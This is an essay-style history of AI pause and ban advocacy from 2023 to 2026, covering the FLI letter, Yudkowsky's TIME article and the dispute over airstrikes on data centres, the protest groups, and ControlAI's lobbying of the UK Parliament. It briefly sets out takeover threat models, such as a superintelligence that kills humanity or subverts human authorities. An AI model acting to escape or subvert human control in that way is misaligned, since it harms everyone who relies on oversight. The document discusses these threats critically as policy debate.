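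Others thought the institute had chosen the wrong moment or the wrong target. The researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner worried that calling for a pause so early would make people ignore later alarms. He also doubted that six months would achieve anything. Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, declined to sign because she believed that language models would not lead to AGI and were distracting the field from work that might. She thought slowing them down could therefore bring AGI closer.

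Daniel Eth, another researcher in the community, thought the letter was a mistake as executed, though he didn't oppose it once it existed. Mowshowitz argued against consulting the community beforehand. He wrote that consultation would have taken perhaps two months, and that a draft shared that widely would have leaked and drawn attacks before it had any signatories.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, then working at OpenAI, asked why the pause should last six months rather than six weeks or six years. Mowshowitz replied that six weeks was too short to accomplish anything and that nobody would agree to six years. That is a reasonable way to choose an opening proposal, but it makes the figure a guess about what companies would accept rather than an estimate of how long safety protocols would take to write.

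Aaronson also asked how anyone would know when to resume. Mowshowitz said he would need very strong checks showing that the risk of extinction was acceptably low. He was uneasy about the letter's requirement to show in advance that a system's effects would be positive, because hardly any technology with wide social effects could meet it. He thought the requirement was close to a ban, and that people who wanted a ban should say so.

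He also disliked the mixture of dangers. In one paragraph, the institute asked whether machines should spread propaganda, take people's jobs and eventually replace humanity. This did little to win over researchers who studied the present harms of AI. The letter's first footnote cites a well-known paper on the dangers of language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues, but Bender attacked the institute for its longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in decisions today. Reuters reported that four experts whose work the institute had cited expressed concern. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan complained that the letter dwelt on speculative risks and ignored the versions of each problem that were already hurting people. *Don't slip into binary thinking about AI* (2023) describes the quarrel as a sign of an "identity-based conflict" between people worried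 about existing harms and people worried about future ones.

Scott Alexander was scornful of the six-month length in *Links For April 2023* (2023), repeating the common complaint that nobody had an argument for why such a delay would help. He added that OpenAI, the company most likely to train something larger than GPT-4 in that time, had announced that it wasn't planning to. He suspected the demand was a compromise, vague enough that people with different reasons for disliking the pace of AI could all sign it.

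In autumn 2023, *Pause For Thought* reported on the EA Forum's September debate about pausing AI. Many of the participants had signed the letter, but the organisers couldn't find anyone to argue for a simple six-month pause. The post called the letter "such a watered-down compromise that nobody really supported it".

Alexander's "nobody" is too strong, since Mowshowitz had written that he would be thrilled if the pause happened. The six months were also an odd thing to defend by September, when they were nearly over. But Alexander's explanation fits Soares and Leahy, who signed because they supported the letter's general direction. For many signatories, signing was better evidence that they wanted some kind of slowdown than that they wanted this particular pause.

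### The one-sentence statement on extinction

In May 2023 another non-profit, the Center for AI Safety, published a shorter text. Its *Statement on AI Risk* is a single sentence saying that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center wanted to make it easier for people to talk about the most severe risks, and to show how many experts already took them seriously. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.’s dangers*, contrasted the statement's brevity with the earlier letter, which called for a moratorium.

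Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of DeepMind signed the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 statement on extinction risk. Their signatures made it harder to dismiss fear of extinction as the fantasy of people who didn't understand the technology. The statement also left signatories very little to disagree about, because it set no deadline or capability threshold and didn't mix extinction with job losses.

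But signing the statement committed nobody to anything. An executive could sign it sincerely and keep training models, reasoning, as Altman had in 2015, that AGI was coming anyway and his own company should get there first. The pause letter is much harder to reconcile with the belief that AGI is inevitable.

The institute gave up wide agreement for a demand that companies could visibly refuse. The center got the company heads' signatures by demanding nothing.

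Mowshowitz later decided the trade had been a bad one. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, written when the institute called for a prohibition on superintelligence in October 2025, he recalled declining to sign the pause letter but being happy that it existed. "This was a mistake", he wrote. He thought the letter had weakened the better statement that followed. Opponents had also used it for years to mock anyone who warned about advanced AI, claiming they must all have wanted a pause in 2023.

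His account of how opponents used the letter is first-hand, since he had spent those years arguing with them. The claim that the letter weakened the extinction statement is harder to check. Even without the letter, opponents could have mocked Yudkowsky's far more drastic article in TIME, which appeared the same week.

### What the letter changed

No company paused in response to the letter. Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, wrote in *The Pause Letter* (2024) on the letter's first anniversary that the companies "have not paused" and had, if anything, sped up. He had no reason to understate the letter's success. OpenAI may have met the letter's terms for a while, if it kept to its announcement that it wasn't about to train a larger model, but only because its own schedule happened to fit them.

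A year later, Aguirre called the letter's proposals "more urgent than ever", but the ones he listed were safety protocols, regulators, liability and public funding, and he didn't repeat the request for a six-month pause. He had also given up on persuading the companies and now wanted legislators to impose safety on them. In 2023 the institute had been willing to accept more powerful systems once somebody could show that they were safe, but Aguirre, its director, now doubted that the benefits of AI required vastly more powerful systems and proposed investing in narrower, controllable ones.

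Newspapers and broadcasters covered the letter heavily, and it persuaded at least one technology journalist. Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little* expressed distrust of Musk and accepted many of the criticisms of the letter, but concluded that a brief pause was a minor request given how fast AI was changing.

The institute claimed more than this, saying in its FAQ that UNESCO used the letter to urge member states to move faster on UNESCO's ethical principles for AI. The claim is specific, but it is the institute's own account. The FAQ also mentions that in the same week the Center for AI and Digital Policy asked the US Federal Trade Commission to stop new GPT releases. The center's president, Marc Rotenberg, had signed the letter, so the complaint looks more like part of the same effort than a result of the letter.

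The letter's connection with later laws and summits is weaker still. Aguirre listed President Biden's executive order on AI, the first global AI Safety Summit in Britain and the European Parliament's approval of the AI Act as progress made that year. He didn't show that the letter caused any of them, and the institute already supported the AI Act when it published the letter. Officials had also seen GPT-4 and the extinction statement before these steps, and either might have prompted them to act without the letter.

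In April 2023, Alexander described a change in what the community thought was politically possible. He wrote that alignment researchers had always assumed their fears sounded too weird for the public and that politics was "a lost cause". They had expected political action to become possible only after a disaster, perhaps one that destroyed a city. Alexander was surprised that the release of a very good language model had been enough. Eight months earlier he had mostly opposed campaigning against the companies. Now he was starting to worry that a campaign might succeed too well and ban AI forever, when he would have preferred ten or twenty years of slow progress. He credited the change to GPT-4, though, and thought a letter reading "AI BAD" would have done as well if people had taken it equally seriously.

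Many more laboratory employees spoke up three years later. In July 2026, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of frontier laboratories signed a letter calling for the ability to control the pace of AI development, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

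## Yudkowsky's call to shut down frontier AI

Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to the pause letter in TIME on 29 March 2023, the day the press began covering the letter. He respected the people who had signed it and thought a six-month pause was better than nothing. But he wanted governments to stop the training of large AI models worldwide and indefinitely, using military force if necessary. Members of the AI safety community argued about the article for days, on LessWrong in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* and on the EA Forum in a thread of the same title that jacquesthibs (2023) started.

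Yudkowsky had once thought such a halt was infeasible. In an earlier interview with Horgan, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, he said that without magical powers or an unshakeable regime, no reasonable law he could decree would delay AI for very long, because computers were already everywhere. By 2023 he thought a coalition of countries could stop AGI, but two days after the article appeared, he wrote that he didn't expect governments to adopt his plan and that he expected everyone to die.

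### From six months to an indefinite halt

Yudkowsky predicts that if anyone builds an AI much smarter than people using anything like present methods, the most likely result is that everyone on Earth dies. He argues that developers don't know how to make such a system care about human beings, and that a system that doesn't care would use the atoms people are made of for something else. He compares resisting it to a ten-year-old playing chess against one of the best chess programs.

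Yudkowsky argued that engineers usually learn from their failures, but nobody would survive a failure to make superintelligence safe, so the safety method has to work the first time. He thought nobody was close to having one. OpenAI planned to have a future AI do its alignment research, and he wrote that DeepMind had no plan at all. It had taken more than sixty years to get from the idea of AI to the systems of 2023, and he thought making superintelligence safe could easily take half as long, or about thirty years. The Future of Life Institute had requested a pause of at least six months.

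This is a loose estimate, since how long one research problem took is weak evidence of how long another will take. A LessWrong reader asked whether a thirty-year delay was impossible, in which case people might as well play with AI while they could. But Yudkowsky's conclusion doesn't depend on the estimate. If nobody knows how long the research will take, a six-month limit is a guess, and a halt should instead last until the research succeeds.

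Yudkowsky argued that the halt should begin immediately because nobody can calculate in advance when a model will become dangerous. A laboratory might pass that point without noticing, he said, so developers can't safely continue until just before it. He also wanted the halt to apply to everybody. Many researchers believed that others would carry on if they quit, so they might as well keep working, and Yudkowsky thought the rest of humanity should step in and solve this problem for them. His case for a ban without exceptions thus relied on the same race dynamics that people in the companies had long cited as a reason to keep building.

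### What governments would have to do

Under Yudkowsky's plan, governments would shut down the large clusters of GPUs, the chips that developers use to train the most capable models. They would also stop all large training runs, limit the computing power anyone could use for training, and track every GPU sold. No government or army would be exempt. If the United States went first, it would have to show China that it wasn't seeking an advantage. Yudkowsky would have liked to exempt systems trained only to solve biology problems, without text from the internet, but he would drop that exemption if it complicated matters at all.

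The limit would have to fall over time, because better algorithms let developers get the same capability from less computing power. If, hypothetically, the power needed halved every year, the limit would have to fall to about a thousandth of its original level within ten years. A limit that low would affect far more than a few giant clusters, and the difficulty Yudkowsky had described to Horgan would return. One commenter on the EA Forum's copy of the TIME article suspected that the world had enough old GPUs to build new training centres. The halt would therefore become harder to enforce the longer it lasted, unless governments also restricted research on algorithms, which Yudkowsky didn't propose in the article.

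His most notorious proposal was that if intelligence showed a country outside the agreement was building a GPU cluster, the signatories should fear war less than a violation of the halt and "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that allied nuclear powers should be willing to run "some risk of nuclear exchange" to reduce the risk from large training runs.

### The dispute over force

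Many readers took this as a call for violence, and Futurism reported that he wanted to shut AI down "by any means necessary". Yudkowsky replied in two addenda. On 30 March he wrote that every law ultimately rests on force, and that an honest advocate should admit it. But he distinguished asking for a law from asking private citizens to attack people. He thought some restrictions on building homes were wrong, for example, but didn't endorse shooting the city councillor who enforced them.

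The next day he denied proposing nuclear strikes. He said he meant that countries should be ready to destroy a dangerous data centre with conventional weapons even if its owner threatened nuclear retaliation. He still supported the taboo against using nuclear weapons first. He wanted governments to announce in advance what they would attack, because he believed a lack of clarity about this had started both world wars.

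The article's wording supports him on both points. But David Mathers, a commenter in jacquesthibs' thread, raised a more serious objection. Yudkowsky was proposing attacks on countries whether or not they had signed the treaty, and Mathers pointed out that attacking a country that never signed isn't enforcing a treaty. Distinguishing lawful from unlawful force doesn't answer this objection, because such an attack might itself be unlawful.

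Yudkowsky conceded that most international agreements bind only their signatories and that the alliance he proposed would be extraordinary. He cited as a precedent Israel's 1981 air strike on Osirak, an unfinished Iraqi reactor. He thought Iraq might otherwise have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait. An EA Forum commenter replied that the strike broke international law and that no treaty had authorised it. The commenter added that countries had limited the spread of nuclear weapons without agreeing to bomb anyone they suspected of having a reactor.

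Another commenter added Israel's 2007 strike on a suspected nuclear site in Syria, and noted that neither attack had led to war. But in both cases, a nuclear power attacked a country without nuclear weapons. The strikes are reasonable precedents for bombing a secret cluster in a small country, but weak ones for attacking Russia, which Yudkowsky used as an example.

Daniel Eth, who had thought the pause letter a mistake, defended Yudkowsky here. He argued that if the major powers agreed to such a treaty, they would try diplomacy and then sanctions before using force, and smaller countries might give in. Rob Bensinger of MIRI agreed, and thought Yudkowsky was unusual only in being frank about what it would mean to treat AGI like nuclear proliferation. Eth is probably right about small countries, but his argument applies only once the great powers have agreed, which is the hardest part of the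 plan.

The risk of war worth accepting depends on how much the halt reduces the risk of extinction. For example, if a nuclear war would kill half of humanity, then counting only people alive today, a treaty that lowered the chance of extinction by ten percentage points would justify up to twenty points of additional risk of nuclear war. A one-point reduction would justify at most two points.

A LessWrong commenter who put the risk of ruin at about 1% thought the proposals were "deranged" at that level, but wrote that at 50% or more everyone would become "Butlerian Jihadists". The commenter also feared that restricting AI would delay life-extending medicine and lead to hundreds of millions of deaths or more. These views are consistent, since a 1% chance of losing eight billion people is an expected loss of 80 million, fewer than the deaths the commenter feared from delay. Another reader replied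 that 80 million was enough to justify several decades of safety research.

Even a much lower estimate of the chance of doom than Yudkowsky's near-certainty could justify accepting considerable risk for a halt. But the case for a halt also depends on some confidence that it would hold, and Yudkowsky said little in the article about how likely that was.

### How readers responded

The article reached the White House within a day. At Karine Jean-Pierre's press briefing on 30 March, the reporter Peter Doocy quoted Yudkowsky's warning that "literally everyone on Earth will die" and asked whether she agreed that this didn't sound good. According to The Independent, she and several others in the room laughed. Doocy said that it sounded crazy, "but is it?" She replied that the White House had seen the letter and understood the concern, and that a comprehensive blueprint had been in place since October.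 She may have been thinking of the pause letter, since Yudkowsky had written an article.

MIRI later claimed that the article was TIME's most visited page for a week, though visits don't show what readers thought of it.

For *AI X-risk in the News*, the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works to raise public awareness of existential risks, tested how media coverage of extinction from AI affected people's views. In April 2023, it recruited 350 American adults online and gave each group of 50 one article or video on the subject. Before and afterwards, participants named three events that could cause human extinction within a century, estimated how likely AI was to cause it in that time, and rated their concern from 0 to 10.

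Among the people who read Yudkowsky's article, 48% showed greater awareness of AI as a cause of extinction. Their average estimate of the probability rose by 11 percentage points, more than for any other item, and their concern rose by 1.3 points. For an item from The Economist, the awareness figure was 52%, a difference of two people in groups of 50.

The study measured only immediate effects and relied on self-reports. People who answer the same questions twice can also guess how the researchers expect their answers to change. Still, the study is fair evidence that the article didn't put off most ordinary readers. It provides no evidence about officials or AI researchers, whose reactions worried the article's critics more.

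Another EA Forum user, lilly, asked four friends outside effective altruism to read the article. Two thought the tone was overdone, but all four came away in favour of more safeguards or slower development. However, the paper *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that talking directly about extinction is unlikely to build the civil society movement that AI safety needs. Both findings could be right, because someone can give a higher number in a survey and then do nothing about it.

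Public awareness rose in the following years. In April 2023, before seeing any of the items, 12.3% of the Observatory's participants named AI among their three possible causes of extinction. The figure was 24% in the Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* and 34% in its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. But the Observatory suggested that faster AI progress and heavy news coverage had caused the latest increase, and one article from 2023 is unlikely to explain much of it.

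### Tone, confidence and quieter work

The day after the article appeared, jacquesthibs wrote that the plan wouldn't work, and argued that proposing it would damage the community's credibility and make it harder to work with people who cared about alignment but still wanted to use AI to improve the world. jacquesthibs was less certain of doom than Yudkowsky and less cynical about the leading laboratories, and thought speeding up alignment research might be a more persuasive cause. A day later, after the article had attracted far more attention than expected, jacquesthibs began to see how it could bring much more investment into alignment.

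Brian Tomasik, another commenter, thought that alarming governments and the public was the most plausible way to slow AI, even if it angered the companies. But like Aschenbrenner, he worried about raising the alarm too early. He thought that if several years passed and nothing very bad happened, people would be harder to alarm the next time.

The fear of lost credibility was reasonable, but the immediate damage seems to have been small. Two months after the article, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind signed the one-sentence statement on extinction risk from AI. MIRI, which soon made an international halt its own goal, found policymakers more receptive than it had expected. Nobody can know whether a milder article would have done better.

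Much of the complaint about tone concerned the article's emotional appeal. Yudkowsky quoted an email from his partner about a little girl who had lost a tooth, and wrote about the grief of thinking she wouldn't grow up. He defended this in the article, arguing that politicians would accept such a large demand only if they understood that their own children would die otherwise. One LessWrong reader liked that he stated the full extent of his request. The reader had seen people elsewhere suspect that the pause letter was a trick by companies losing the race, and thought nobody could suspect that of Yudkowsky's proposal.

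The complaints about tone don't count against the plan itself, since a calmer article could have proposed the same one. Mathers' objection does count against the plan, as does the doubt about whether a falling limit on computing power could last. The article's confidence is a problem of both tone and substance. Two of lilly's friends noticed gaps in the argument, and one of them saw no reason to assume an AI would want people's atoms. Yudkowsky had largely asserted his premises without defending them, perhaps for lack of space. He and Nate Soares argued for them at length in their 2025 book.

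### "Only Law Can Prevent Extinction"

The dispute over violence returned in 2026, after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's house. Yudkowsky responded with *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*, dated 13 April on his LessWrong page. He also answered opponents who had claimed for three years that he wanted to bomb data centres. He wrote that he had never used those words and had only supported state action against a data centre that broke an international ban. TIME had given him one day to write the original article, but he thought he had phrased that part carefully.

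Yudkowsky's main argument against private violence is that it wouldn't work. If Demis Hassabis tried to close DeepMind, Google would replace him, and if a government ruined one AI company, others would buy the chips. A ban therefore has to apply everywhere, which attacking one person or building can't achieve. The same reasoning casts doubt on Grace's hope of slowing AI by persuading ten lab leaders.

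One commenter thought Yudkowsky had misunderstood how an attacker might reason. An attacker might believe that Altman was speeding up the race and that removing him would gain time. Yudkowsky partly addressed this by writing that stopping 5% of AI research would delay the end only slightly, but people who agree with lc that every day of delay is worth having might want even that. They find his other argument more convincing, that violence loses the public sympathy any government would need before agreeing to a ban. A commenter who had reviewed studies of protest was 80% confident that violent protests don't work and 90% confident that peaceful ones do. Another replied that researchers have little incentive to publish evidence in favour of violence.

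Yudkowsky also improved his account of legitimate force, now stressing that people can predict a good state's use of force and avoid it by obeying known rules. In his view, force against a country outside the treaty can meet that test if the country receives a clear warning. He gave the example of North Korea, with about 50 nuclear bombs, stealing chips for an unmonitored data centre. He said the United States and China should tell North Korea to shut the data centre down, or they would destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubted that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, but thought the other countries should go ahead despite the risk.

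The ban had become a little milder. In 2023 he had wanted to shut down all the large clusters, but now he proposed collecting the specialised chips in a limited number of data centres and allowing their use only under international supervision. He denied that this would require a worldwide tyranny. He wrote that some people in the 1940s and 1950s had wrongly thought that only a world dictatorship could stop every country from getting nuclear weapons.

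Nuclear non-proliferation, which Yudkowsky cites as a model for his ban, slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but didn't stop North Korea from getting them. His ban would have to work much better, because on his premises a single violation could be fatal. It has a better chance while a violator would need to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips, but that advantage will shrink if better algorithms make dangerous models cheap to train.

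## Protest and campaign groups from 2023

After the pause letter and Yudkowsky's article, a few activists set up organisations to keep up the pressure. PauseAI, its American branch PauseAI US and the more confrontational Stop AI tried to win over the public, while ControlAI concentrated on legislators.

### Marches and blockades

The Dutch software entrepreneur Joep Meindertsma founded PauseAI in Utrecht in the spring of 2023. PauseAI wants a treaty that halts the training of general AI systems more powerful than GPT-4 until developers can guarantee that the systems are safe. Its volunteers hold legal demonstrations and write to politicians. In May 2024, before an international AI summit in Seoul, they protested in thirteen countries, mostly in small groups.

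Holly Elmore, who had previously worked on animal welfare, founded PauseAI US. One of her early protests took place outside Meta's building in San Francisco on 29 September 2023. It was about "irreversible proliferation", the worry that once a company lets anyone download a model, nobody can recall it, which is a narrower complaint than PauseAI's. Elmore and Rob Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, both attended. In *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI Safety Advocacy*, jacobjacob later brought them together to discuss whether such protests were a good idea.

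Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter started Stop AI in the San Francisco area in 2024. They wanted a permanent ban on AGI and used civil disobedience to campaign for it. Members blocked the entrances to OpenAI's offices, and police arrested several of them. One objection is that blockades inconvenience office workers without interrupting training, which runs on computers elsewhere. Defenders of the blockades replied that arrests bring press coverage and a chance to describe the danger in court.

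A more serious objection is that confrontational protest may attract people willing to use violence. In November 2025 OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices after an alleged threat from a man who had been associated with Stop AI. The group distanced itself from him and reaffirmed its commitment to non-violence.

PauseAI had a similar problem in 2026, although it had kept to legal protest. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the man suspected of attacking Sam Altman's house had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public Discord server over about two years, under the name "Butlerian Jihadist". PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Posting on a public server doesn't make someone an organiser, but Transformer also points out that arson could look like the lesser evil to a young man who believes superintelligence will kill everyone. Activists who spread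 that belief therefore have a particular reason to keep explaining why violence would fail.

Elmore was still speaking at demonstrations in 2026, but no legislature had adopted PauseAI's pause or Stop AI's permanent ban.

### Elmore's case for a public campaign

Elmore set out her reasons in September 2023. She wanted an indefinite global moratorium on frontier models, lasting until it was safe to proceed. She thought the AI safety community was neglecting half of the available methods, because it played an "inside game" of working within companies and governments but had almost no "outside game" of putting pressure on them from outside. She attributed this partly to the community's preference for technical work and partly to the public's dismissal of the risk, until recently, as science fiction.

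She drew on the example of animal welfare. One charity, the Humane League, campaigned against the meat producer Tyson Foods while another, the Good Food Institute, welcomed Tyson's investment in meat grown from cells. She thought the two approaches helped each other because companies are more willing to make deals with moderates when they fear radicals. She expected public anger to make AI companies more willing to let outsiders test their models.

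Her evidence that the public would listen came from polls of American adults. In the week after the pause letter, YouGov found that 58–61% supported a pause on AI research, depending on the wording. The research group Rethink Priorities repeated the poll and found 51% support. In August 2023, 58% still supported a six-month pause. Another poll that month found that 76% worried about extinction from machine intelligence and 82% wanted to go slowly on AI.

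These large majorities are good evidence against the fear that ordinary people would find a pause absurd. But like the Existential Risk Observatory's survey, they don't show that anyone would act on that opinion, for instance by changing their vote.

Elmore also cited campaigns that had worked, including those against slavery, for women's suffrage and against drunk driving, though she granted that causes are hard to prove in such cases. Because all her examples were successes, they show that advocacy can work but not how often it does. Her list includes the temperance movement, which won a national ban on alcohol in the United States in 1920 and lost it in 1933. This makes it an awkward precedent for campaigners who need a ban to last until a hard technical problem is solved.

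Elmore's most practical example was American environmental law. Federal agencies must assess the effects of certain projects before construction begins, and an assessment takes 3.4 years on average. She argued that if AGI might be five years away, a few years of added paperwork would be a "godsend". Grace had also noticed that officials often slow industries without meaning to. Elmore wanted them to slow AI on purpose, by requiring companies to prove their products safe before building them.

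Like Yudkowsky, she saw no point in waiting for more dangerous models, and she added that nobody knows how long it takes to win support for a pause. She worried most that AI would become a partisan issue. If Donald Trump called for a pause, she wrote, his opponents might turn against the idea overnight. She proposed a broad coalition to counter this, though she thought AI would become political whatever the activists did.

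### Resistance from inside the community

Many people in the community still preferred to work quietly with companies and officials, for the reasons Alexander had given in 2022. People repeatedly told Elmore that rude or inexperienced campaigners would make everyone else lose their access. She replied that the companies didn't need the community and would give it little in return for its politeness. She also thought the quiet approach confused the public, who couldn't see why people would help build a technology that they themselves considered deadly.

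Richard Ngo, then a researcher at OpenAI, also wanted AI to develop more slowly, and he thought public advocacy for strong government measures could be valuable. But he feared that activism would harm the community's culture. A movement of curious people absorbed in a technical problem might turn into a gloomy one whose members proved their virtue by refusing to pay for ChatGPT. He was especially afraid that they would come to oppose useful alignment research because it made companies look responsible, as some environmentalists oppose nuclear power and carbon capture.

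Another reader suggested the reverse of Ngo's view, that technical researchers might make steady progress and still be too late, while activists built a coalition like the environmental movement, which has moved enormous sums into clean energy. Ngo agreed that the movement had succeeded with renewables but doubted that this success would carry over, because alignment is harder to measure and less limited by money. Others pointed out that he worked for one of the companies in question, and he added a disclosure to his post after a reader asked for one.

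Ngo was probably right that movements come to value displays of commitment for their own sake. That is a reason to watch a campaign's culture, as he concluded himself, but he didn't claim that the activists should stop.

The quarrels could be bitter. In one, an EA Forum user cited the researcher Carl Shulman's argument that society's willingness to pause is limited and would achieve more if saved for later. Elmore replied that getting a pause at any time meant starting to ask for it now, and that the idea would grow more popular as people got used to it. She accused the other user of looking for permission to stay on a corrupt path. After a moderator asked her to step back, she said that she would stop commenting and that she had met with snobbery ever since she began advocating a pause.

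In June 2025 Elmore wrote in *Holly_Elmore's Quick takes* that Shulman had since told her he meant only unilateral pauses. She added that effective altruists saw themselves as a "technocracy elite, not as humble grassroots organizers". Shulman's published remarks partly support the explanation Elmore reported. He said he might feel differently about a binding agreement among the great powers, but he also ranked an early pause low among the things he would ask of policymakers.

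Some critics supported advocacy but wanted it done better. *The Sorry State of AI X-Risk Advocacy, and Thoughts on Doing Better* draws on public opinion research to distinguish persuasion, which tries to change what people believe, from framing, which changes how much weight they give to beliefs they already hold. Persuasion works very badly on people who know a subject well. If that is right, campaigners should find it easier to persuade politicians new to AI than researchers who have argued about it for years.

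### ControlAI in the British Parliament

ControlAI tested this on many politicians. Andrea Miotti started the organisation in 2023. He had previously worked at Conjecture, Connor Leahy's AI company, according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*.

García Martínez describes her work on the British campaign in *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. She and her colleagues had no contacts in Parliament when they began in September 2024. By February 2026 she had given 140 introductory briefings, 126 to parliamentarians in person and the rest to their staff. At the end of these briefings, ControlAI asked each politician to sign a short public statement.

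The statement says that Nobel laureates, scientists and company heads have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It distinguishes useful specialised AI from superintelligence, which "would compromise national and global security", and calls on the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful systems.

Early readers in Parliament told García Martínez that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". More than a hundred politicians did, which is good evidence against the old belief that talk of extinction would end the conversation. But the wording made signing easier. Signatories only acknowledge that eminent people have warned of extinction, a reference to the Center for AI Safety's statement of May 2023, and Labour MPs who sign are asking a Labour government to do what it had already promised.

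The first ten supporters were the hardest to find. After 40 or 50, supporters began introducing colleagues, and meetings became easier to arrange. By 5 May 2026 the statement had 125 signatories, according to lgonza in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* Of these, 93 sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three staff members did most of the work. Of the politicians who attended a meeting and weren't already supporters, nearly half signed.

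lgonza belongs to a group that works with ControlAI, and ControlAI commented on a draft. The analysis, which discloses this, ranks the campaign among the fastest in recent British politics. Its own figures allow a rough check:

| Campaign | Signatories | Months | Per month |
|--|--|--|--|
| ControlAI, all legislatures | 125 | 16 | 7.8 |
| ControlAI, Westminster only | 93 | 16 | 5.8 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 | 7.3 |
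| The Big Ask, for a climate law | 412 | 42 | 9.8 |
| Zero Hour, for a later climate bill | 246 | 66 | 3.7 |

Counting only Westminster, ControlAI gained supporters more slowly than the People's Pledge and the Big Ask, both of which counted only MPs. The sixteen months are also counted from December 2024, although García Martínez dates the first briefings three months earlier. Still, the Big Ask had at least three times as many people working on Parliament, and its supporters already accepted that climate change was real. ControlAI did well for a tiny team with an unfamiliar subject.

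ControlAI's success supports Elmore's theory less than it appears to. The group has a mailing list of more than 200,000 people, and its British subscribers sent politicians over 10,000 emails. lgonza estimates that these emails produced five to ten signatories, or one for every thousand to two thousand sent. About one in two private meetings produced a signatory. Emails may have helped in ways this estimate misses, for instance by making an MP more willing to accept a meeting. But on these numbers, ControlAI won support in Parliament mainly through private meetings, which are closer to the inside game, though with legislators instead of companies.

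### From regulation to a ban

Politicians who had signed wanted to know what to do next. One interrupted García Martínez to say that they could "go home very aware and still not know what to do". ControlAI then began to steer the conversation towards a prohibition on superintelligence.

In a speech on 8 January 2026, a member of the House of Lords asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence on British soil and to seek an international ban. Three weeks later, Lord Hunt of Kings Heath opened a debate on an international moratorium by thanking ControlAI for its support. The website Parallel Parliament (2026) reproduces both speeches.

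In March the Labour MP Alex Sobel, with ControlAI's help, proposed an amendment that would let ministers order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency. Eleven other MPs backed it. The amendment was milder than a ban, since companies could build what they liked until an emergency occurred, and British ministers could not use it to shut down data centres abroad. The government later rejected the "kill switch", according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*.

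On 8 September 2026, Sobel introduced the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, which ControlAI had drafted. It would ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence and provide for controls on anything that might lead to it. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) quotes its definition of superintelligence, which covers an AI system able to cause serious damage to British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the human authorities.

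This is an unusual definition of superintelligence. A system that was poor at most tasks but brilliant at cyberattacks might qualify, which the bill's supporters might welcome. A harder problem is that nobody can observe what a system can do before it exists. In practice, the ban would therefore depend on the controls on precursors to superintelligence, and those controls would affect companies that deny they are building it.

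More than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, in support of the bill (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. Bills from backbench MPs rarely become law without the government's help, and Mondaq expected this one to go little further than its second reading, scheduled for 13 November. Sobel argued in PoliticsHome that the bill would force the government to reckon with the threat.

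The supporters also didn't all want the same thing. Luciana Berger, who leads the campaign in the Lords, told Fortune that success would mean official recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, reports her complaint that the country was being left behind. Miotti wanted to go much further and ban superintelligence. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, he claimed that merely slowing the path to it would do nothing about the danger. That is too strong even on his own premises, since a slower path leaves more time to agree on a ban.

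ControlAI also works abroad. By March 2026 it had briefed 279 lawmakers and more than 90 congressional offices in the United States, according to *ControlAI's 2025 Impact Report* (Andrea, 2026). The report also credits ControlAI's work with a series of hearings in the Canadian Parliament. Miotti's staff shared a draft ban with members of both American parties. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar later announced a ban of their own, though sharing the draft is not evidence that ControlAI shaped their bill. The *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from Senator Sanders's office proposes a new agency to enforce the ban and a "corporate death penalty" for violators.

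### What the British government did

For most of 2026, ControlAI gained attention without changing the law. On 28 September, a minister repeated that existing regulators would deal with most AI systems at the point of use (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, was due to lead a debate on regulating advanced AI on 19 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) calls it the first debate on the subject in the Commons chamber.

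Unequal access to ministers helps to explain the gap. lgonza counted at least 530 ministerial meetings with the AI industry and its supporters between late 2024 and the end of 2025, and about one with ControlAI. Backbenchers can ask questions and sign letters, but ministers decide which bills pass.

Burnham changed his tone on 30 November, when he told a committee of MPs that AI was approaching a tipping point and that humans must always keep control of it. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* announces a new Cabinet committee on AI and a plan for a "Manchester Compact" among members of the G20, which Britain would chair in 2027. The compact would cover human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit.

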